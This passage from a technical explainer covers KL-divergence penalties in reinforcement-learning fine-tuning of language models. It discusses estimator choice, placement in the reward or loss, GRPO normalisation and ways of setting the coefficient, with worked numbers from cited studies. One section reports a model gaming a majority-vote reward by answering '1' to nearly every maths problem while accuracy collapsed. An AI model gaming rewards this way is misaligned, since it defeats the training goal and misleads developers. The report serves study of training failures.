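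∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of Σₜ [Σ_{s≥t} log-ratio of token s] · ∇log π(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Log-ratios from before token t drop out, because token t cannot change them and their products with its gradient average to zero. In the film example, the response was "It was absolutely wonderful":

| Token | Its own log-ratio | Sum from this token to the end |
|---|---|---|
| It | −0.22 | 2.55 |
| was | 0.00 | 2.77 |
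| absolutely | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| wonderful | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A token-level penalty using k2 is zero for "was", since both models give it the same probability. The cumulative version gives it a penalty of 2.77 nats because the policy then generated "absolutely wonderful". In a single sample, much of that penalty is due to chance, since "was" could have led to more ordinary text. Over many samples, however, tokens that tend to lead to unusual text receive larger penalties.

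A penalty in the reward includes these later effects automatically when the algorithm credits each token with all the rewards that follow it. However, a sum over thousands of later tokens can have high variance. One way to reduce the variance is to subtract a leave-one-out baseline from each response's total log-ratio. This baseline is the average total log-ratio of the other responses to the same prompt.

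When token-level k3 is used in the loss, the text before each token comes from the policy, but the derivative averages over possible next tokens using the reference model's probabilities. Tang and Munos point out that the result is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses, not even the forward KL.

Researchers disagree about whether to include the effect on later tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* argues for token-level penalties in reasoning and tool use, where responses are long and rewards are reliable. On question answering with a search engine, a Qwen2.5-3B model averaged 10.6% when trained with WARP, which penalises the KL over whole responses, and 31.2% when trained with GRPO and a token-level penalty. WARP also differs from GRPO in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the form of the penalty.

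### Tests of placement on Qwen and Llama

Shah and colleagues compared the placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss, at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The policy generated five responses of up to 1,024 tokens to each prompt, and the algorithm compared each response's reward with the average reward of the other four. They used each batch for a single update, so the training text always came from the current policy.

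| Estimate and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL over whole responses | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL over whole responses minus token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every coefficient except 0.1. For Qwen, the paper's text lists the unstable coefficients as 0.3 and 1, but a figure caption lists them as 0.1 and 1. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as training with no penalty, as expected for a term that averages to zero. With four updates per batch instead of one, every Qwen run with k1 in the loss collapsed, but a run with k1 in the reward remained stable.

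Of the two stable settings, k1 in the reward performed better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6.21% higher with k1 in the reward on two maths tests and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% in maths and 3.65% in the sciences. These are relative improvements averaged over tests, not percentage points.

The paper attributes the gains to the unbiased gradient, but they could also arise if k1 in the reward restrains the policy less than k3 in the loss at the same β, since smaller coefficients gave better scores within each setting. In checkpoints of the Qwen runs, the forward KL from the reference model stayed lower with k3 in the loss, while the policy's randomness was lower with k1 in the reward. This would fit a weaker restraint from k1, but the authors say that the measurements do not directly explain the difference in scores.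 Tang and Munos compared policies at the same KL instead of the same β and found little difference on the same maths problems.

Another experiment gives the gradient explanation some support. Adding an estimate to both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the product rule, so the gradient is correct for both k1 and k3. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way for 150 steps at β = 0.1. Using k3 in both places beat using it in the loss alone and did best of all the settings on the science tests, while k1 in the reward did best in maths. But supplying the missing term may also have changed the strength of the restraint, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either.

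None of this shows that using a penalty is better than using none. When the same group trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the run without a penalty did best.

### Why a penalty in the reward can fail under GRPO

Other researchers have seen training collapse with k1 in the reward, the setting that worked best for Shah and colleagues. A likely reason is that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, while the algorithm in Shah and colleagues' on-policy experiments subtracts an average but does not divide.

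Suppose all four answers to a prompt are correct, and their log-ratios are 2, 3, 4 and 5 nats. Without a penalty, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero. With β = 0.001, the penalised rewards are 0.998, 0.997, 0.996 and 0.995. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The advantages are the same at β = 1. When the answers to a prompt are all correct or all wrong, every positive β gives the penalty the same strength.

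Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, describe the distortion more generally. They show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes training maximise 2 · arcsin √p for each prompt instead of p, the probability of a correct answer. The slope of this function is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01, so training gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or solves. The division also rescales any penalty inside the reward, so the penalty's strength varies from prompt to prompt.

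One method calculates the GRPO advantage from the original rewards and then subtracts the penalty. Each token's advantage falls by β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. This future-KL correction needs no extra pass through either model, because the software already has the log-ratios.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 12,000 maths problems. With the penalty inside the reward, all three runs collapsed. The table gives the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over their six maths tests.

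| Model | No penalty | Token-level penalty in the loss | Future-KL correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

The correction had a clear advantage only for the largest model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary penalty in the loss scored 5 points higher than the correction on the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition, and 9 points higher on the 2025 AIME. That model even outscored the best 30-billion-parameter run on the 2025 AIME. Such reversals suggest that much of the variation has little to do with the penalty. The paper's margins of error are based on resampled test answers, not repeated training runs, so they don't show how much of the variation is due to chance.

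In *KDRL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) saw a similar collapse when they penalised departures from a stronger teacher model instead of the starting model. Training failed early when they added the log-ratios to the reward before GRPO's normalisation, but it was stable when they put k2 in the loss. The choice between reward and loss therefore depends on the rest of the algorithm, even when k1 in the reward has the correct gradient in theory.

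### Correcting for text from an older policy

All three estimates assume that the current policy generated the text. In large runs, the text often comes from a policy several updates old, because generating text while updating the policy saves time.

The error can be large. Suppose the current policy gives the two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but the sampler still gives each a probability of 0.5. The average of k1 over the sampler's text is −0.22, although the true KL is 0.19. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each response's estimate by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the sampler. Here the weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and the weighted average is 0.19, which equals the true KL.

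Weights of this kind become unstable for long responses. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the current policy than under the sampler, the weight for the whole response is about 21,000. Developers can use a separate weight for each token, which keeps the weights manageable but does not correct for differences in the text before each token.

Importance weights can also repair the gradient of k3, provided that the software differentiates the weight as well as the estimate. Call the weight w. Then

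∇(w · k3) = w · [k3 · ∇log π(y|x) + ∇k3]

The brackets now contain both parts of the product rule, so the penalty works in the loss and targets the reverse KL at each token. Shah and colleagues credit this observation to Zhang and colleagues. If the software treats the weight as a constant, the weight corrects for the older sampler, but k3 still targets the forward KL.

*EMA Policy Gradient* uses the same idea for text from the current policy. It multiplies k3 by the token's probability divided by a frozen copy of that probability. This ratio equals 1, so it leaves k3's value unchanged, but it adds a term to the gradient. In the full gradient, the terms containing u cancel, leaving the log-ratio times ∇log π(y|x), which is exactly the gradient of k2 in the loss for every sample. Once the gradient is correct, k3's lower variance as an estimate of the KL therefore gives no benefit.

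Yao and colleagues point out that PPO's update rule multiplies each advantage by a token-level importance weight, which also corrects any penalty included in the advantage. This weight does not correct a penalty added to the loss as a separate term, as in the original GRPO.

Shah and colleagues tested the uncorrected settings with a sampler that lagged well behind the policy, by up to about ten updates (an asynchrony level of 10). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle where given numbers must be combined to reach a target. They used β = 0.005 and a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. None of the four placements gives an unbiased gradient for whole responses under these conditions.

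The results still resembled those from text generated by the current policy. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. On the later tests of the maths model, k1 in the reward again did better than k3 in the loss. The penalty helped here, unlike in the program-prediction experiment, which used text from the current policy.

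### Exact KL over the most likely tokens

Part of the noise in these estimates comes from looking at only one token per position. Language models usually concentrate their probability on a few tokens, so most of the KL at a position comes from a small part of the vocabulary. *EMA Policy Gradient* calculates the KL exactly over the policy's k most likely tokens (this k is unrelated to k1, k2 and k3). It then samples one token from the rest of the vocabulary to estimate their contribution. Memory use grows with k instead of the size of the vocabulary.

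Adding these two parts gives the right value but the wrong gradient, because the derivative of the exact part includes the gradient of the top k tokens' total probability. Over the whole vocabulary, the total is always 1, so its gradient is zero, but the total over the top k can change. Without a correction, this term moves probability from the most likely tokens to the others. The method therefore subtracts a correction whose value is zero and whose gradient equals this term.

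On the search-engine questions, GRPO with sampled k3 averaged 34.8% when the reference model slowly followed the policy. Replacing k3 with the top-k version of the forward KL, at k = 32, raised the average to 42.3%. Since k3 in the loss also targets the forward KL at each token, the gain suggests that a less noisy gradient helped. Leaving out the sampled token lowered the average only to 42.2%.

For the reverse KL, the top-k version averaged only 36.4%, but it reached 42.5% when the authors added back the push towards less likely tokens. Most of that improvement therefore came from encouraging variety, not from a more accurate KL. These results are for one 3-billion-parameter model on one kind of task.

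Keeping only the top tokens can also destabilize training, as Xu and colleagues found when they kept a teacher model's most likely tokens and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. All other tokens then had zero probability under the teacher, so the reverse KL severely penalized the policy for giving those tokens any probability. The policy's longest responses filled with repetition.

### On-policy distillation

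Distillation trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher, usually on text the teacher wrote, so the student gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the student on its own text, but a single reward for a long answer does not show which step went wrong. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes a method that combines the two, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher grades every token.

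The grade can be the log-ratio with its sign reversed:

reward for a token = log π_teacher − log π

Xu and colleagues show that maximising this reward minimises the reverse KL from the student to the teacher. The teacher replaces the reference model, and the penalty becomes the whole reward. The student also starts far from the teacher, where the forward and reverse KL have very different gradients. For both reasons, gradient errors are more serious than in ordinary training, where a small penalty accompanies a task reward and the policy starts at the reference model.

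Xu and colleagues combined this method with rewards for correct answers, using a student with 1.5 billion parameters and a teacher with 7 billion. Across six maths tests, the student averaged 51.4% at the start, 54.6% after GRPO alone, 56.1% after distillation alone and 56.8% after both, with k2 in the loss. Replacing k2 with k3 gave similar rewards during training but lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 1.4%, a small difference on a test of 30 problems.

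The effect was much larger when Tang and Munos trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the 70B version without any task reward. With k3 in the loss, training barely reduced the reverse KL. The correct gradient for single tokens reduced it steadily. Including each token's effect on later text reduced it faster, and the leave-one-out baseline and the cumulative sum each helped further.

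## How large should the penalty coefficient be?

With a correct gradient, the developer still has to choose β. Researchers have tried values from 0.0001 to 2, but these values are hard to compare. The same β can be a strict penalty in one training setup and almost no penalty in another, depending on the scale of the reward, the length of the responses and how the software normalises both.

### What a value of β depends on

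The optimal policy depends only on the ratio of the reward to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect on it as halving β.

Ziegler and colleagues fixed the reward scale by normalising their reward model so that its scores for the reference model's text had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They used a β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. At these values, a one-standard-deviation increase in a summary's score offsets 10 more nats of departure from the reference model in the news task and 33 more in the Reddit task.

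Length matters because the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens. Suppose β is 0.01 and the log-ratio averages 0.02 nats per token.

| Response length | Total log-ratio | Penalty on the sum | Penalty on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 2 nats | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 tokens | 200 nats | 2.0 | 0.0002 |

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the penalty is 0.0002 per token, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens has a penalised reward of −1, while a wrong answer of 100 tokens has −0.02. Training then favours the short wrong answer, although the policy has moved equally far from the reference model at each token in both answers.

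Subtracting the average log-ratio per token removes this growth, but it also makes the penalty much weaker, because dividing the sum by the length has the same effect as dividing β by the length. For the 10,000-token answer, the averaged penalty is as weak as a summed penalty with a β of 0.000001.

Averaging the penalty inside the loss doesn't change its balance with the reward if the reward term is averaged over the same tokens. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), a study of a web-browsing agent, averages both k3 and the reward term over the tokens of a response, so the advantage at each token is still weighed against the full β. Long answers are at no disadvantage, because each token's penalty depends only on its own log-ratio.

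GRPO's normalisation makes the effective penalty coefficient depend on how much rewards vary within a group. When the penalty is in the loss, GRPO divides the task reward by s, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but not the penalty. Since r/s − β · KL equals (1/s) · (r − sβ · KL), the effective coefficient is sβ. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. The effective coefficient is therefore 0.5β when the policy solves a prompt half the time, and about 0.14β when it solves the prompt 2% or 98% of the time.

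These figures assume large groups. With 16 answers per prompt and a success rate of 2%, about 72% of groups contain no correct answer. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so only the penalty affects the update, unless the software discards the group.

Dividing by s also cancels the reward's scale, because doubling all the rewards doubles s. The web-agent study subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by s. Its penalty therefore has the same strength relative to the reward on every prompt, but that strength depends on the reward's scale.

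### What the sweeps found

Developers usually choose β with a sweep, training the same model several times with different coefficients. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rate the results of a sweep for InstructGPT. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor models. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02, and the team used 0.02 by default.

They also tested whether a larger β could prevent the losses on public tests, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without pretraining updates. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the default, the losses remained, and the reward fell significantly. The reference model in this experiment was the original pretrained GPT model, so the penalty was pulling the policy towards the model whose skills it had lost. The penalty probably failed because it compares the two models only on the training prompts.

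In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) tested a range of penalty coefficients using PPO on models based on LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. The table gives most of their results. The scores, where higher is better, come from a reward model and don't include the penalty.

| β | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −2.86 | −2.84 | −2.77 | −2.24 | −1.85 | −2.07 | −2.21 | −2.13 |

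In theory, raising β can never increase the expected reward of the optimal policy, but in this sweep the reward rose until β reached 0.2. The paper attributes the low scores at small coefficients to unstable training, so the results reflect how well PPO worked as well as where the optimum was. The sweep also favours 0.2, because the other settings came from the best earlier run and stayed fixed. Each score is an average over only 400 responses.

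These two sweeps used learned reward models. Many recent recipes with verifiable rewards use a much smaller β, such as the 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, and at this size the exact value seems to matter little. *AGPO* (2026) compares 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As β rose, single-attempt accuracy fell slightly on all five maths tests, for example from 77.2% to 76.8% and 76.3% on MATH. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts changed by less than one percentage point on every test, so the penalty showed little sign of preserving a wider range of solutions. In a similar sweep up to 0.001, *iGRPO* (2026) reports the best overall score at 0.0001, but uses 0 to reduce computation because the differences were small.

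Other recipes still use larger coefficients. Lambert reports that open-instruct, an open-source training library, currently uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05, applied in the loss. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) describes a sweep of coefficients for Llama-3.1-8B agents in Crafter, a survival game. Coefficients from 0.1 to 0.2 gave similar results, and 0.1 worked best. At 0.05, the agent tended to make one plan at the start of a game and never revise it, while at 0.3 it attempted many invalid actions. The researchers had removed the learning-rate warm-up to make the test of stability harder, so the safe range may be wider in ordinary training.

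*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also reports the best results at the middle of three coefficients, 0.03. But the weight of an exploration bonus increased as β decreased, keeping their product constant, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a weaker penalty from that of a larger exploration weight.

Sometimes every value in a sweep leaves the model worse than it was before training. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model that explores a scene to reach a target viewpoint had a success rate of 24.8% before reinforcement learning, 15.0% after training with β = 0.05 and 9.4% after training with β = 0.01. The stronger penalty only limited the damage. Lambert reports a similar trade-off from TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the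 final recipe has no penalty.

### What a very small coefficient can still do

At β = 0.001, a reward of 1 offsets the penalty for 1,000 nats of divergence, and the exp(1/β) limit on the odds hardly restricts the policy. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time. The filtered model, which keeps only the correct answers, diverges from the reference by log 100 = 4.6 nats, so its penalty is 0.0046, less than half a percent of the reward for a correct answer. The optimal policy is therefore almost always correct, and the penalty mainly affects how it divides its probability among the correct answers.

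A run may stop long before it reaches the optimum. In one sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues knew the reward function, so they could estimate the best possible reward at each KL divergence. After 2 million sampled continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the policy's reward was still well below this estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap. When a run ends early, its result depends on the path of the updates as well as on the optimum.

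A small penalty usually has little influence on a single update. With k2 in the loss, a token with a log-ratio of 2 nats receives a push of 0.002 at β = 0.001, while a typical advantage is around 1. But the reward's pushes from correct and wrong answers partly cancel, and both disappear when every answer in a group gets the same reward, while the penalty keeps pulling towards the reference model. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) describes how this steady pull can eventually hold the policy at a point where it balances the reward gradient. The cumulative effect depends on the number of updates, and a short run may end before the pull has much effect.

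A coefficient of 0.001 can have a substantial effect in two situations. One is when the penalty is summed over a long response. The 10,000-token answer from the earlier example has a total log-ratio of 200 nats, so its penalty is 0.001 × 200 = 0.2, a fifth of the reward for a correct answer. A correct answer with a total log-ratio of 100 nats would score 0.1 higher than one with 200 nats, and training would favour the higher-scoring answer.

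The other case arises when k3 is in the loss and training has made a token much rarer. If the token is now 1,000 times less likely than under the reference model, the ratio u in k3's gradient is 1,000, and the push at β = 0.001 is about 1, as strong as a typical advantage. The policy seldom samples such a token, but when it does, the update strongly raises the token's probability.

In the SuperHF sweep, a stronger penalty led to a higher reward, which suggests that the penalty can have a large effect on the path training takes. But that experiment used coefficients a hundred times larger than 0.001, and the sweeps of very small coefficients on maths problems found only small differences.

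### Adjusting β to hold a KL target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made the results hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target for the KL and let the software adjust β during training:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

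new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

Suppose the target is 10 nats and the software measures a KL of 15 nats. The KL is 50% over the target, so the error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2. The controller then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.02. A β of 0.1 becomes 0.102, which increases the pull towards the reference model on the next update. If the KL stayed at 15 nats, β would double after 35 updates. At 11 nats the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 9 nats β falls by 1%, and below 8 nats it falls by the maximum of 2% per update.

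Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 nats for descriptive ones. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so these targets allowed about 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses the same rule with 0.2 in place of 0.1, which raises the largest change per update to 4%. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* also implements the rule and lets the developer set the starting coefficient, the target and the speed of adjustment.

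An advantage of a KL target over a fixed β is that it doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. If the developer doubles every reward, the policy moves further from the reference model, and the controller raises β until the KL returns to the target. But the target does depend on response length. A target of 10 nats allows an average of 0.1 nats per token in a response of 100 tokens, but only 0.01 in a response of 1,000.

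An older rule makes much larger adjustments. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* includes a version of PPO that doubles β when the KL is more than 1.5 times its target and halves β when the KL is less than the target divided by 1.5. With a target of 10, a KL of 15 would leave β unchanged, but a KL of 15.1 would double it. The starting value hardly matters, because the rule corrects it within a few updates.

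This rule controls the KL between the policies before and after a single update. Large corrections are fairly safe there because that KL responds to β immediately, whereas the KL from a frozen reference model builds up over many updates and responds slowly. Doubling β after every update until the reference KL fell would probably make β far too large, which may be why Ziegler and colleagues used small steps. The penalty worked less well than clipping in the original PPO experiments, but *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still uses the doubling rule, with a target of 0.02 and β limited to between 0.01 and 5.

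### β as a Lagrange multiplier

Another approach starts from a limit on the KL and derives the penalty from it. The aim is to maximise the expected reward while keeping the KL at or below a limit d. The standard method for such problems introduces a Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets the price of exceeding the limit. Here the multiplier is β, and the objective is

expected reward − β · (KL − d)

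Training alternates between improving the policy at the current β and adjusting β in proportion to KL − d, where d is the KL limit, without letting β fall below zero. With a limit of 10 nats, a measured KL of 15 nats and a step size of 0.001, β rises by 0.005. If the policy never reaches the limit, β falls to zero and the penalty disappears. If the limit restricts the policy, β settles at the extra reward per nat that the best policy could gain from a small increase in the limit.

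This method can overshoot. As long as the KL is above the limit, β keeps rising, even if the KL is already falling. By the time the KL reaches the limit, β is too high, so the KL continues to fall. Then β falls too, but it can drop too low before the KL recovers.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain these oscillations with control theory. The ordinary multiplier update is integral control, which responds to the running total of past errors. They add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. When the KL is above the limit but falling quickly, the derivative term reduces β before the KL reaches the limit. They test the method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with safety limits, not on language models. They also introduce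 a way to make the controller insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost.

Ziegler and colleagues' rule has the same weakness as the ordinary multiplier update, although they call it a proportional controller. Each update changes log β by roughly a tenth of the error, so log β is a running total of past errors. Unlike the ordinary update, the rule changes β by a percentage instead of a fixed amount, and it limits the size of each change.

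*Pixelis* (2026) uses all three terms to train an 8-billion-parameter model that works with images. The target KL is 0.15 nats per token, within a permitted range of 0.10 to 0.20, and β can vary from 0.001 to 100. Suppose the measured KL has just risen from 0.17 to 0.20 and the running total of errors is 0.10. The proportional term is 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, the integral term is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and the derivative term is 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003. Together they raise β by 2.3%. According to the paper, this method settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional rule.

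### Why most recipes returned to a fixed β

Both software and individual recipes show the return to fixed coefficients that Lambert describes. TRL, a widely used training library, dropped its version of the adaptive controller when its developers rewrote the code. Mukobi and colleagues borrowed a recipe but replaced its adaptive coefficient with a fixed one of 0.2. Lambert doesn't explain the change, but several reasons seem likely.

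The controller's original purpose was to make research runs comparable. A developer who wants one good model has less reason to make different runs end at the same KL. Even Ziegler and colleagues used fixed coefficients for their summarisation tasks.

A controller also requires the developer to choose a target, a speed of adjustment and sometimes limits on β, instead of β alone, and the right target is no easier to know in advance than the right β. In training for reasoning, responses can become much longer as the policy improves. A controller with a fixed target for the total departure over a response would then raise the penalty at every token, even if the policy's departure per token hadn't changed.

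The KL measures how far the policy has moved but not whether the move was useful. The controller therefore weakens the penalty when the KL is below the target, even if moving further would only exploit errors in the reward model, and strengthens it when the KL is above the target, even if the policy moved because it learned to solve more problems. A fixed β lets the policy move further when the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. And if performance is nearly the same for every β between 0 and 0.001, as in the *iGRPO* sweep, there is little for a controller to improve.

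Some researchers still report large benefits from adaptive control. In *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, Chai (2026) adjusts β during DPO training, raising it temporarily on batches where the model is uncertain and gradually changing its baseline to hold the KL near 0.04. Two language models acting as judges preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained with a fixed β about 86% of the time.

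This is weak evidence for a KL target, because the experiment used about 300 training pairs, 120 updates and one random seed, with no human evaluators. Chai's explanation is also puzzling, because the controller raises β when the KL is too high, yet Chai argues that a high β makes DPO drift further from the reference model, as the gradient is initially proportional to β. A larger β does bring DPO's optimum closer to the reference model, but 120 updates may be too few for this to outweigh the effect of the larger gradients.

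### Lowering β during training

A schedule changes β at times chosen in advance, without measuring the KL. Most schedules start with a stronger penalty and relax it later. (Replacing the reference model with a newer copy of the policy also relaxes the penalty.)

In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) reduced β in steps while training models to answer questions by writing database queries. The model could run draft queries and inspect the data before giving a final answer, and most of the reward depended on whether the final query returned the right result. They set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and 0 after that. The penalty was in the loss, and GRPO divided the reward by the group's standard deviation, so the effective coefficient varied between prompts. The software discarded groups in which all 16 attempts had the same result, where the penalty would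 have been the only training signal.

They compared this schedule with using no penalty (β = 0 throughout) on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google. The scheduled run's accuracy was 2.09 percentage points higher when each model gave its single most likely answer, and 1.96 points higher when each chose the most common result from 16 attempts. The policy's entropy, a measure of the randomness of its choices, fell from 0.40 to 0.10 without the penalty, but only to 0.20 with the schedule. Without the penalty, entropy collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stopped improving, while the scheduled run was still learning after step 100.

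The comparison helps to separate the penalty's effect on the path of training from its effect on the optimum. Neither run had a penalty after step 80, so both were then maximising the same objective, and the gain, if it is real, must have come from the path. The likely explanation is that the early penalty kept the policy trying different queries for longer, which gave it more successes to learn from. This fits Dymetman's small experiment, in which starting from a policy trained with a moderate β reduced later collapse.

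The gain is about 32 of the 1,534 test questions, and reinforcement learning with the schedule improved the model by only 3.33 points in total. One comparison on one small model isn't enough to tell whether the schedule would help elsewhere. The researchers also used the schedule for their main model, which has 31 billion parameters, and its accuracy rose steadily. But its entropy started at only 0.17 and fell to between 0.02 and 0.08, so the model kept little randomness under the schedule.

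*Dropout-GRPO* describes a smoother schedule that ties β to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Many runs lower the learning rate gradually towards zero. With a fixed β, this shrinks the effects of the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so the point where they balance stays the same. If β falls in proportion to the learning rate, then when the learning rate has halved, the reward's effect is half its original size and the penalty's is a quarter. The balance point moves away from the reference model, so the policy can keep moving.

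The paper presents the balance under a fixed β as a problem, but a fixed penalty is meant to create that balance. Lowering β changes the objective, and by the end of the schedule almost no penalty remains. The policy may still stay fairly close to the reference model, because the updates have become too small to move it much further away.

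## When does the penalty become too weak or too strong to guide training?

The penalty's strength at a given β also changes during training, as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's. Once the policy almost never produces a behaviour, the penalty may do little to bring that behaviour back. But a single token that has almost no probability under one of the models can produce a penalty large enough to dominate an update.

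### The maximum cost of collapse

If a policy always gives the same response, and the reference model gives that response with probability p, the reverse KL is −log p. For p = 0.01 this is 4.6 nats, so at β = 0.001 the penalty subtracts 0.0046 from the reward. The penalty then stops rising, because the policy already puts all its probability on that response.

Giving up a single behaviour often produces an even smaller KL divergence. Suppose the reference model checks its working in 20% of its responses. A policy that never checks, but otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions, has a reverse KL of −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats. Most of this divergence arises before the behaviour disappears completely. In the example where the reference model splits evenly between two responses, reducing one response's probability from 0.5 to 0.01 raises the KL by 0.64 nats, and eliminating it adds only another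 0.06.

Collapsing onto one long text incurs a larger penalty, because any particular long text is improbable. If a policy always writes the same 1,000-token solution, and the reference model gives each token a probability of about 0.6, the reverse KL is about 511 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty is about half the reward for a correct answer. But a policy can also collapse onto one final answer while still varying the text before it. If the reference model reaches that answer 2% of the time, the reverse KL can be as low as 3.9 nats, however long the responses are.

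Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, use this difference to explain a failure of training without answer keys. In the method they study, the model answers each question several times, and every response that agrees with the most common answer receives a reward. The policy can therefore get the full reward by always giving the same answer. They argue that the penalty steers the policy towards this shortcut because changing a few answer tokens incurs a much smaller penalty than changing a long chain of reasoning. They also prove that the penalty for collapsing the reasoning is at least proportional to its length.

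The lemma assumes that a fixed share of the reasoning tokens each incur at least some minimum penalty. For example, if 200 of 1,000 tokens have a k3 of at least 0.5, the total is at least 100. The assumption is reasonable for text with many open choices, but not for routine text. When a policy settles on a token that had a probability of 0.9 under the reference model, k3 is only 0.005. The result also holds only if the software sums the penalty over tokens instead of averaging it, and a policy can still lower the total penalty by writing less.

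In one experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the policy came to answer "1" to almost every maths problem, although "1" was correct for only about 2.4% of them. The training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Even if the reference model had given "1" a probability of one in a million after the reasoning, k3 for that token would have been 12.8. With the penalty coefficient of 0.005 used in the experiment, the penalty would have been 0.064, compared with a reward of 1 for agreement.

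Ye and colleagues avoided the collapse by blocking updates to the answer tokens, so that the reward could change only the reasoning. They also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to each answer's share of the votes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the blocking.

### How the gradient vanishes

A low maximum cost would matter less if the penalty kept pulling the policy back. Near a collapse, however, the pull fades too. In the two-response example, let π be the policy's probability for response 2, v its log-odds and v_ref its log-odds under the reference model. If response 2 earns Δ more than response 1, the gradients with respect to v are

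gradient of the expected reward = π(1 − π) · Δ

gradient of the reverse KL = π(1 − π) · (v − v_ref)

Both gradients contain the factor π(1 − π), which approaches zero as the probability of either response approaches zero. The table gives the size of each gradient when Δ = 1 and the reference model assigns each response a probability of 1/2. Training also multiplies the KL gradients by β.

| Probability of response 2 | Reverse KL (nats) | Reward gradient | Reverse-KL gradient | Forward-KL gradient |
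|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.090 | 0.198 | 0.400 |
| 0.01 | 0.637 | 0.0099 | 0.045 | 0.490 |
| 0.001 | 0.685 | 0.0010 | 0.0069 | 0.499 |
| 0.000001 | 0.693 | 0.000001 | 0.000014 | 0.500 |

As the probability π falls from 0.1 to 0.000001, v − v_ref grows about sixfold, but π(1 − π) shrinks by a factor of 90,000. The forward-KL gradient does not contain π(1 − π), and its magnitude approaches the reference model's probability for the lost response.

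For a single prompt, the shared factor slows the policy's approach to the point where reward and penalty balance, but doesn't change that point. It can do much more damage when many prompts depend on the same parameters.

### When a model learns to refuse everything

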